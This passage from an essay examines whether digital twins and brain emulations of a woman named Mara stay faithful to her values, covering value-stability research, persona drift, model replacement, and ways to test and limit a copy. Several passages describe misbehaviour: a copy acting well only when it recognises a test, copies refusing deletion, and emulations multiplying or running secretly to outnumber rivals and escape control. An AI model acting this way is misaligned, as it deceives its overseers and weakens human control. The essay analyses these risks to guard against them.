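| One to two years | 0.56 | Earlier work cited by Smallenbroek and Stanciu |
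| One year (2008 to 2009) | 0.532 | Leijen and colleagues |
| Three years (2017 to 2020) | 0.525 | Leijen and colleagues |
| Four years, people in their twenties | 0.69, then 0.77 | Vecchione and colleagues |
| Twelve years (2008 to 2020) | 0.441 | Leijen and colleagues |

In the Dutch panel, the correlation was hardly lower after three years than after one. If people's values had changed fast enough to lower it to 0.53 in the first year, it should have kept falling. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is therefore probably noise, such as careless answers and questions that measure a value poorly. The Dutch panel used an older questionnaire, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu scored some of its values from only one or two items. That may be why people in their twenties, whose values should be less settled, look more stable in the study by Vecchione and colleagues than the Dutch panel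 does.

Dividing the 12-year correlation by the one-year correlation roughly corrects for the noise, if the noise lowers every correlation in the panel by the same proportion. The result is 0.441 / 0.532, or about 0.83. This is an upper estimate, because people's values presumably changed a little in the first year too.

People also varied widely around these averages. Leijen and colleagues compared how each person ranked nine values at the start and at the end. The correlation between the two rankings was above 0.70 for half of the people but below 0.47 for a quarter, and Mara could belong to either group.

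Other studies broadly agree that adults' values change slowly. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) studied 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years and described their value priorities as highly stable. Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe the stability in the same results as moderate. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a review of 25 samples, found moderate to high stability even among people going through potentially life-changing transitions.

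When people's values do change, they tend to change in the same direction. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two German panels, which ran for 18 and 26 years, and found that as people got older, they cared more about others, security and tradition, and less about power and achievement. If Mara and her emulation both followed this trend, their values would change without growing apart.

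People seem to be bad at foreseeing such changes. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much they had changed in the past ten years, how much they expected to change in the next ten, or both. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot and would change relatively little. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they will change. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves. People may have exaggerated how much they had changed, in which case their forecasts could be about right. Asking people for a forecast and checking it ten years later would settle the question. Until someone does that, Mara's confidence that she will always want the same things is weak evidence that she will.

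### Two lives from one starting point

The studies compare a person with that person's earlier self. Mara and her copy would both change after the copy is made, so they should usually end up further from each other than either is from Mara as she was when copied.

Suppose that people's scores for benevolence correlate 0.6 with their scores ten years later. If we measure scores in standard deviations from the average, then:

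Mara's later score = 0.6 × starting score + her own changes

Copy's later score = 0.6 × starting score + its own changes

If Mara started 2 standard deviations above average, she and the copy would each be at 1.2 on average ten years later, but either could easily be 0.8 higher or lower. The two later scores share only the starting score, so their correlation is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The typical gap is 0.89 standard deviations between Mara and her earlier self, and 1.13 between Mara and the copy.

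This calculation assumes that the copy started with exactly Mara's score, that it changes as much as a person does, and that its changes are independent of hers. The last assumption is probably too pessimistic for an emulation, which would share Mara's temperament, memories and father, and might react to his death much as she would. But an emulation without a body, a job or a home might change more than people do. If its later score correlated at only 0.4 with its starting score, it would correlate at 0.24 with Mara's later score.

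The figure of 0.6 is only an illustration, and real figures of that size include noise. With the corrected Dutch figure of 0.83 over 12 years, two independent lives would correlate at about 0.69. If the twin was a poor likeness to begin with, and its starting score correlated only 0.5 with Mara's, the 0.36 would fall to 0.18.

### A copy that never changes

Never letting the copy change would avoid half of this problem. Its later score would equal Mara's starting score, and its correlation with her score after ten years would be 0.6 instead of 0.36. But a frozen copy still goes out of date. If Mara decides at 60 that her father's last operation was a mistake, a copy from when she was 50 will keep consenting to similar operations.

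People's priorities also vary from hour to hour, so even the hour at which a copy is made matters. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner would rather stay. After each of three dilemmas, participants filled in part of Schwartz's questionnaire. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help people think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI.

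Compared with the people who only read, those who had a conversation moved towards personal goals and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), mainly because they came to care more about things like achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model, the difference had almost disappeared. The session typically took less than half an hour.

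This experiment suggests that if Mara filled in a questionnaire for her twin just after discussing her career with a chatbot, the twin might copy values she held for only a few minutes. If she then consulted the twin every day, it might influence what she wanted, and the two could grow more alike because she was copying it. Rahman and colleagues did not test repeated conversations, and their experiment is not evidence that chatbots make people more selfish in the long run. But they cite an earlier exercise, designed to change people's values, whose effects were still measurable four weeks later.

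### Drift in a digital twin

If nobody alters a digital twin's weights or prompt, the twin that Mara starts up in ten years will be the same as today's. But it can change within a single conversation. Researchers call it persona drift when a model gradually loses the character it was told to play.

A language model chooses its next words based on all the text in its context, including its own earlier replies. If each letter and its reply totaled 1,500 characters, then after 86 exchanges the correspondence would be longer than Peng and colleagues' 128,000-character records. By then the twin would be modeling Mara partly on its own replies.

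The formula that Betley and colleagues use to explain how models adopt personas suggests that the twin would drift toward the base model's ordinary assistant. Suppose the twin's replies are slightly too polite and balanced, so that each is 1.5 times as probable from the assistant as from Mara. Ten such replies together are about 58 times as probable from the assistant. If the model treats them as evidence about whom it is playing, it will write the next reply more like the assistant, which adds to the evidence. A long record of Mara's own words would counteract this, and real models may not weigh evidence so precisely.

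Other people's letters could have the same effect. Gilg and colleagues could often change which task a model preferred by altering one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. If the clinic writes, "As a doctor, you will of course want to try everything," the twin may treat that as a fact about Mara. One sentence should matter less when it is part of a long record, but a sentence in a letter about her father could be the only one on that subject.

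We can't judge how serious this is from the tests of twins described earlier, because they used surveys and short conversations. To measure drift, someone would have to ask a twin about its values at the start of a long correspondence and again after a hundred letters, then compare both sets of answers with the person's own.

One remedy is to start a new conversation for every letter, with only the original record in the prompt, but the prompt would then leave out the visit that the twin promised Mara's sister the day before. Developers therefore usually want some kind of memory, in which the system stores notes or old messages and looks them up later.

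Memory can carry drift from one conversation to the next. Guo and colleagues found that looking up old messages helped mainly with opinions, so new messages saved to memory may change the opinions a twin gives. If the memory starts with 5,000 letters by Mara and the twin adds 20 a day, half of the letters signed "Mara" will be the twin's after 250 days.

The effect is stronger if the company rebuilds the twin from recent letters. To use invented numbers, suppose Mara turns down half of the favours people ask of her, and each new twin's refusal rate is 90% of the rate in the letters it was built from, because the base model tends to be helpful. The first twin refuses 45% of requests. The second, built from the first one's letters, refuses about 41%, and the tenth refuses about 17%. Each twin differs little from the one before. The company could prevent this particular decline by labelling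 the twin's letters and excluding them from the record. But if the twin has taken over Mara's correspondence, she will have written few new letters to use instead.

### A new model under the old record

Sooner or later the company will replace the base model. It can give the new model the same record of Mara, so it may tell her that her twin has only become more capable. An adapter usually can't be moved to the new model because it consists of adjustments to the old one, so the company would have to train a new adapter on her email.

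Researchers who build twins from the same records with different models have in effect tested what happens when a twin's model is replaced. In Zhang and Ma's test, the rate of vaccine refusal among twins ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%, depending on the model. If a company with 1,000 customers switched from the model with the highest rate to the one with the lowest, the number of twins that refused would fall from 94 to 2. At least 92 twins would change their answer although nothing had happened to the people they represented.

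Overall accuracy can hide such changes. With the same full records, Park and colleagues' twins were 72.8% accurate when run on Claude Opus 5.5 and 69.0% accurate on Qwen3.5-27B. The two models would differ on only 3.8% of the answers if they shared as many mistakes as possible, and on 58.2% if they shared none. The actual figure is probably well between these, since both models are poor at predicting unusual people. But if a company reported only the two accuracy scores, Mara couldn't tell whether it had changed a few of her twin's opinions or most of the ones the twin had been getting wrong.

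A person who changes her mind about vaccines can usually point to something she read or saw. A twin whose views change because its underlying model was replaced has no such history, and may invent one if asked. The replacement also affects every customer's twin overnight, so the views of thousands of twins may shift in the same direction while their originals go on as before.

### Eighty-three years in a month

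An emulation learns from experience as people do, and it might have far more of it. If Mara's emulation ran at 1,000 times human speed, it could live through about 38 years while she was away for two weeks.

So the two lives in the earlier calculation need not be equally long. After four days, Mara would have barely changed, while the emulation could have changed as much as people do in a decade. If each further decade multiplied the correlation with its starting score by 0.6, the correlation would fall to about 0.01 after a month. That is almost certainly too low for a human, because values settle with age. Leijen and colleagues found little change in the average importance of values in the oldest generation.

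But it isn't clear that an emulation's values would settle in the same way. Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe a theory that people's personalities develop as they commit to roles such as parent or colleague. A fast emulation would have trouble keeping up Mara's roles. If her sister paused for ten seconds on the phone, the emulation would experience almost three hours of silence. Most of its company would have to be other emulations. There are also no studies of humans that cover an adult life lasting centuries.

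The company could limit the emulation's drift by running it less, because drift depends on how much the emulation experiences. If the company gave it one hour of experience a day and paused it the rest of the time, it would live through only about five months in ten years. But it would then be much like a frozen copy and would go out of date as Mara changed. It would also do very little work, and a company that charged for that work would want to run it for longer.

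### Starting again from a saved state

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a way to get a lot of work from emulations without letting their values drift. The operators save the state of an emulation whose motives they trust. They start a copy from that state, have it work briefly, delete it, and start another from the same state. No copy runs long enough to change much, and the operators can run any number of copies at once.

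Operators could learn an emulation's loyalties beforehand by testing its copies in staged situations and examining the software. They could also choose when to save the emulation. If it works best when rested and interested, they could save it in that state and start every copy from there. Shulman thinks this could multiply the output of emulations several times on tasks that take less than an hour.

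For this to work, the copies have to accept deletion. Shulman calls a group of emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for common aims a superorganism, and he gives several reasons why someone might join one. A person who agrees with Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters might think losing an hour was no worse than forgetting a night's drinking. Another might care more about a cause than about any one copy's survival, as some soldiers care more about a cause than about their own lives. Shulman expects competition to favour such people, because they would be more productive than emulations that insisted on staying alive.

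In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replies that the method could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind. Suppose one copy of Mara spent a year on her father's care and another spent a year on her finances. Restarting both from the saved state would discard two years of learning, and the single copy that was best on average across both jobs might be worse at each than the specialist. The copies could leave notes, but judgement is much harder to pass on that way than facts.

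Shulman partly anticipates this. If a job takes longer to learn, the operators can save a new state after the copy has learned it and make more copies from that. But the new state would also include whatever the copy had come to care about. If values were a small, separate part of the mind, the operators could keep the knowledge and restore the old values. Hanson doubts that values can easily be separated, and thinks that finding and removing differences in them might be expensive. I think he is right about a human brain. A year of looking after her father would teach Mara what he can bear and also change how much she minds his pain, and I find it hard to see how anyone could save one without the other.

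Hanson also thinks that emulations don't need to share values to work together, because property, contracts and trade already let strangers cooperate. An emulation could agree, before its copies existed, that each would begin with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to run. Such agreements may answer Shulman's argument about economic advantage. They are less useful to Mara, who wants a copy that keeps caring about her father in situations no contract covers.

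How bad it is to delete copies depends on what is lost when one is deleted. If each copy worked for one subjective hour before deletion, keeping one copy at work around the clock would mean 8,760 deletions a year at human speed and 8.76 million at 1,000 times that speed. Someone who thinks each copy is a person with its own life to lose will regard this as mass killing, while someone who accepts Parfit's view may regard each deletion as more like forgetting an hour.

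Mara's consent before the scan only partly justifies deleting the copy, because the copy might feel differently when its hour is nearly over, as the magician's duplicates do in *Mother of Learning*. Operators want to delete the copy before it changes, but one of those changes could be that it no longer agrees to be deleted. If they ignored its objection, they would be using consent given by an earlier state to override what the copy wants now.

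Competition would also affect which values survived. Drawing on Hanson's *The Age of Em*, Oesterheld suggests in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* that emulations unwilling to make short-lived copies would be at a strong disadvantage. Those that remained might come to think that a clan of copies matters morally much more than its individual members. Oesterheld regards such predictions as very uncertain. But if he is right, a population's values could change a great deal even if no single copy had time to drift, because emulations that valued their own survival in the ordinary way would be outcompeted.

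### When a change is an improvement

People are glad of some changes in themselves. In *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, adults became less materialistic and less purely self-interested, and most probably wouldn't want to go back. A copy of Mara made at 25 might still care mainly about her career, and the older Mara might be horrified to learn that it was making decisions for her father.

Restoring an agent to an old state to prevent drift also preserves its faults and keeps it from coming to see that it was wrong. Shulman points out that operators could use identical, unchanging copies to staff a police force that upheld a liberal constitution or one that kept a tyranny in power forever.

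A copy's endorsement of a change in its values is only weak evidence that the change was an improvement, because the copy would endorse most changes afterwards. If Mara's emulation stopped caring about her father, it would presumably not regret the change, because regret would require some of the concern it had lost. The Russian nobleman who gave up his socialism was also content with his new opinions. Suppose that agents endorse 95% of their good changes and 90% of their bad ones. If a change was as likely to be good as bad, learning that the agent endorses it would raise the probability that it was good from 50% to about 51%.

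Asking the earlier Mara instead has the opposite fault. She judges by her current values, so she will tend to reject any change that conflicts with them, including some she would have come to welcome. Looking at how the change came about is more informative. If the emulation stopped giving to the hospital because it learned that the money was being wasted, Mara can read the same accounts and see whether they persuade her. She has no such evidence to consider if it stopped because a software update weakened its sense of loyalty.

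Many cases fall between these two. After decades of reading about medicine without any contact with patients, the emulation might conclude that Mara's father should have every treatment available, while Mara, after ten more years on the wards, might conclude that he should be left in peace. Each could give reasons, and neither has necessarily made a mistake. Each might have reached the other's view after the same experiences. But he is Mara's father and the clinic is asking for her decision, so even a change that made the emulation wiser could make it less suited to answer for her.

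## What would justify trusting a particular copy

Some people already let AI copies of themselves talk to employees and customers, and in a few experiments agents have made deals for people. So far, most of the evidence that these copies are faithful is that they sound like the person. Before Mara gives her copy her bank password, she needs to know how often it would make the same decisions she would, especially when she would choose differently from other people.

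### Copies already at work

Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital-currency company Circle, trained an agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal company messages. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), it began as a writing assistant, but Allaire was so impressed by how well it captured his thinking that he opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can consult it before bringing something to him. Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast about product management, refers people to Lennybot, which has about 100 conversations a day. When a reporter told it that her imaginary sweets company would sell to children, it replied that her real customers were their parents.

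These copies mostly give advice, which people can ignore, but other developers want copies to act. Sentience, an assistant launched in March 2026, draws on a user's emails, notes and social media. Its founder's own twin told Fast Company that the long-term aim is a twin that can "eventually operate on your behalf". *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) describes a future in which twins attend first interviews in place of job candidates.

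Mark Thomas, who runs a consultancy and has built a twin of himself, is more cautious. He spent five weeks adding safeguards, including a rule that the twin pass any decision beyond its authority to a human. Allaire's twin already talks to employees, but Thomas says in IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader* that such twins are not yet ready to deal directly with clients and employees.

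There seems to be no published comparison of these copies' decisions with those of their originals. Allaire relies on his own impression. The Fast Company reporter used Sentience for about a week and found that it imitated the reporter's writing quirks almost uncannily and could predict opinions on design news. But people judge likeness largely by manner, as the friends did in *Who are you?* A copy may write like its original but decide differently, just as two doctors who trained together may write alike but disagree about when to stop treating a patient.

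### Agents that bargained for people

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a market in which agents traded for 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that its model, Claude, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each agent then had $100 to spend and haggled without consulting the employee it represented. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the real goods. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

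One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had guessed his taste correctly, but he probably would not have bought a second one. A copy of Mara could make the same mistake with anything she likes but already has enough of.

Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people unknowingly had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. People hardly noticed the difference. Of the 28 who had the stronger model in one version and the weaker one in another, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 the weaker one's. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time. Mara's satisfaction with her copy would therefore be poor evidence that it was serving her well. Anthropic did not have the employees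 bargain for the same goods themselves, so the experiment can't show whether the agents chose as the employees would have.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI's moves with people's own. In the study, 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three. Depending on the game, an AI could advise the players, coach them or act for them, and they could decline its help at each turn. The AI's proposals created more total gain for the group than the players' own. But when it only advised or coached, players changed or ignored its suggestions and traded much as people do without AI. When it acted for them, they could not filter its proposals this way, and they seem to have gained more, although the evidence for individual gains was only suggestive.

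The experiment used a game with a score, and those corrections mostly lowered it. But Mara may overrule a copy because it has left out something she cares about. An agent that scored higher by ignoring her objections would do well in this experiment and might still be a bad copy of her.

### Choosing for a patient

Medicine is a more demanding case, and researchers have long studied how well people choose for each other there. When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors usually ask a relative to decide as the patient would have. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report the results of their review of 16 studies in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma, and their surrogates, mostly relatives, tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate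 pairs, the surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median of 71% for studies relevant to dementia, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

Knowing the patient well seems to help less than one would expect. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the default next of kin. The review also found no benefit from discussing the patient's wishes beforehand, although one of the dementia studies did find one. Surrogates may also bring in their own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. It suggests that some errors come from differences in how much risk each partner would accept.

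A copy could be right more than 68% of the time without knowing anything about the patient. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that ignored who the patient was. It predicted that people would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

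Even a very high accuracy score can mean little when almost everyone gives the same answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and their surrogates to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so answering yes for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

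### A copy at the bedside

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes building a digital twin of a patient, called the P4, to help others make treatment decisions when the patient can't. Developers would fine-tune a language model on the patient's emails, medical records and past treatment decisions, and ideally on answers the patient gave, while well, to questions about possible treatments. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how strongly, and how much say they would want their family to have.

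Nobody had tested such a system when they proposed it. They based their case partly on the model trained on Dennett's writings, though they acknowledge that such work concerns style and argument rather than medical preferences.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that the patient's record either contains evidence about the decision or does not. Suppose Mara once wrote to her sister that she would never want to live on a ventilator. Her family should read that letter themselves, because she might have been joking or writing after a terrible shift, and fine-tuning discards the date and tone that could help them tell. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will guess from what people in general want and phrase the guess in her words, which makes it look better founded than it is. Marchegiani would use AI to search the record and show the family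 what the patient actually wrote.

I think she is right about the letter and about the danger of a familiar voice. But a record can also contain hundreds of weak clues, such as how Mara talks about her own patients and which risks she has taken. No single clue would settle the question, and a family could not easily weigh them together. A predictor might be able to weigh them, but its makers would have to show that it can.

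Georg Starke and Ralf Jox argue in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024) that digital twins do not respect patients' autonomy, partly because a model would not understand a patient's reasons. They then helped build a predictor that used ordinary machine learning instead of a language model. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes how it used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The most accurate of its three versions was right 70.6% of the time. All three did better than the participants' partners, even the one that had only demographic facts, so a program can predict a person's choice better than their partner can without any information about that person's values.

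Language models have produced similar figures. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of choices. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then stopped improving. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between an early prototype and its users. How impressive that is depends on how often an impersonal rule would agree with the same users. The result would be worthless if the rule agreed 90% of the time rather than, say, 60%.

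The clinic's question to Mara's copy is harder still, because it is about her father. If he can't decide for himself, Mara has to predict what he would want, and the copy has to predict her prediction. Suppose she would be right about a yes-or-no choice of his 68% of the time, and the copy would match her answer 80% of the time, whether or not she was right. The copy would then be right about him 61% of the time (0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2). It might do better to look in Mara's letters for what her father has said than to predict what she would say.

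The same technology is safer to use while patients can still correct its output. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that the P4 could draft instructions for patients to correct. Mara and her father could do this now, and the clinic would then have his decision instead of a prediction.

### A test that would count as evidence

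Nobody can fully check a prediction about a patient who can no longer decide. As Earp and colleagues point out, even someone who recovers may have changed. Mara is well, so she can test her copy more thoroughly. For several months, the copy could record how it would handle each request, bill and donation, and Mara could make her own decision before looking at the copy's.

The copy must not see these decisions or any message in which Mara discusses them, or it could score well by looking up the answers. Decisions she hasn't made yet are the safest to use. The same questions should go to a model that knows nothing about her and to someone close to her, such as her sister. The model's score shows how much of the copy's success comes from predicting what most people would do, and her sister's score shows whether Mara already has a better alternative to the copy.

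Suppose Mara makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and does what the impersonal model predicted in 80 of them. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| Who predicts | Right on the 80 ordinary decisions | Right on the 20 unusual ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no personal data | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Copy A | 79 | 3 | 82 |
| Copy B | 68 | 14 | 82 |
| Her sister | 64 | 12 | 76 |

The two copies have the same total, but Copy A has learned almost nothing that sets Mara apart. Copy B correctly predicts most of her unusual decisions, but it sometimes predicts an unusual decision when she makes an ordinary one. Testing only the unusual decisions would also be a mistake, because a program that always contradicted the impersonal model would get all 20 right and the other 80 wrong. Which copy is better for Mara depends on how serious each kind of error is. If the unusual decisions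 include her father's care and the ordinary ones are about newspaper subscriptions, she should prefer Copy B. She might also ask her sister, who predicts the unusual decisions nearly as well.

Some of the decisions need real stakes, because Park and colleagues' twins were much better at predicting people's attitudes than at predicting their choices in games played for money. The test should include donations that Mara actually makes and favours that take up an evening of her time. The copy should also have to carry out its choices, perhaps in a simulated bank account, instead of only recommending them.

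Mara would also have to repeat the test. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care, so a copy that passed this year may be out of date next year. She would need to test the copy again if its base model changed, too. Mara should answer some of the questions twice herself, to see how often even a perfect copy could be expected to match her.

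She would need to check many decisions to judge the copy. A copy that was right on 40 out of 50 could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 67% to 89%, so the test would not reliably distinguish it from her sister. Rare, serious mistakes are even harder to rule out. If the copy made none in 100 decisions, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about four a week at 20 letters a day.

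Even if the copy's decisions matched Mara's for a long time, its aims could still differ from hers, because it might behave well only when it recognised that it was being tested. Good results would therefore justify trust mainly in similar decisions made under similar conditions. After a year of good results, Mara might let the copy pay bills up to a limit but still require it to check with her before making decisions about her father.

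### Who answers for a mistake

If the copy makes a costly mistake, someone has to pay for it. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided a related case, Moffatt v. Air Canada, in 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

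This suggests that Mara couldn't get out of a promise by blaming her copy, but the analogy is limited. The chatbot represented a company and was not a copy of anyone. It gave a customer wrong information, whereas Mara's copy could spend money or consent to an operation. The airline was responsible for its own website, but Mara would share control of her copy with the company that built it and the developer of the base model. If an update to the base model made the copy accept a treatment she would have refused, blaming her would seem unfair, but the clinic would have relied on a message with her name on it. Other courts also don't have to follow the tribunal's decision.

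Anthropic says that the legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist. *Skapa en AI-klon*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS on AI twins of employees, describes uncertainty about who is responsible when a twin makes a mistake and whether the employee or the employer owns the twin.

The company should probably be responsible for faults in the copy, and Mara for the powers she gave it. Blaming a digital twin wouldn't help anyone it harmed, because it has no money to pay them. An emulation might own property and answer for what it did, but then it should also be free to refuse the work. In hospitals, a simpler solution is to let the prediction inform the relative, who still makes the decision. This is the mildest option that Shalowitz and colleagues consider. Mara's sister would then have to answer to the family for the choice, whereas a copy could only explain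 it in words.

### A faithful copy of whom?

A copy that passed every test would do what Mara would do, so anyone with no reason to trust Mara would have no reason to trust it either. Her father could rely on it about as much as he relies on her, which may be a lot. A stranger competing with him for the clinic's last bed should expect less from it.

Whether a copy can be trusted matters far more if emulations become powerful. Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, argues that emulations would not be aligned with humanity, because people are not aligned with one another. People want food, safety and admiration for themselves but, like Stalin, may care little whether others get them. Dearnaley cites the need for locks as evidence that people don't reliably want what is good for each other. He thinks that only an agent with no self-interest could safely hold superhuman power, a standard that even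 very good parents do not meet. Since emulations could run fast, copy themselves and perhaps improve themselves, he considers uploading more dangerous than AI unless a well-aligned AI already exists to police it.

The argument is a convincing objection to giving unlimited power to a copy of just anyone, but a much weaker objection to giving Mara's copy a budget, because people already trust each other with budgets, backed by audits and courts.

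Dearnaley also worries that power would corrupt even a decent person. He cites the saying that power corrupts and the historical record, in which very few autocrats have served their citizens well. But he concedes that autocrats may be a biased sample, because ruthless people may be more likely to seize power. We therefore can't tell from the record how much power changed them.

Caution is warranted even if power does not corrupt, because Mara has spent her life among colleagues, regulators and relatives who could object to what she did. Her honesty in those conditions is limited evidence of how she would behave if she could think 1,000 times faster than anyone who might stop her. She has never made a decision in that position, so the test could not include one.

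Wyeth's answer is to have many emulations restrain one another, which does not require every original to be a saint. But this works among people partly because no individual is stronger than everyone else combined. An emulation that acquired enough hardware could run a million copies of itself and outnumber all its rivals. Dearnaley suggests that all copies of one person should share a single vote, which would stop the emulation from winning an election by copying itself but not from using force. Emulations run secretly on a private server could not band together with anyone outside it.

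Wyeth accepts that an emulation society would need effective government, and he expects people to put enormous effort into planning for one if uploading becomes practical. Much would depend on whether control of the hardware stayed divided among many people. Mara can do something similar on a small scale. If her bank caps the copy's payments and her sister sees the statements, the copy can do only limited harm, whatever it turns out to value.
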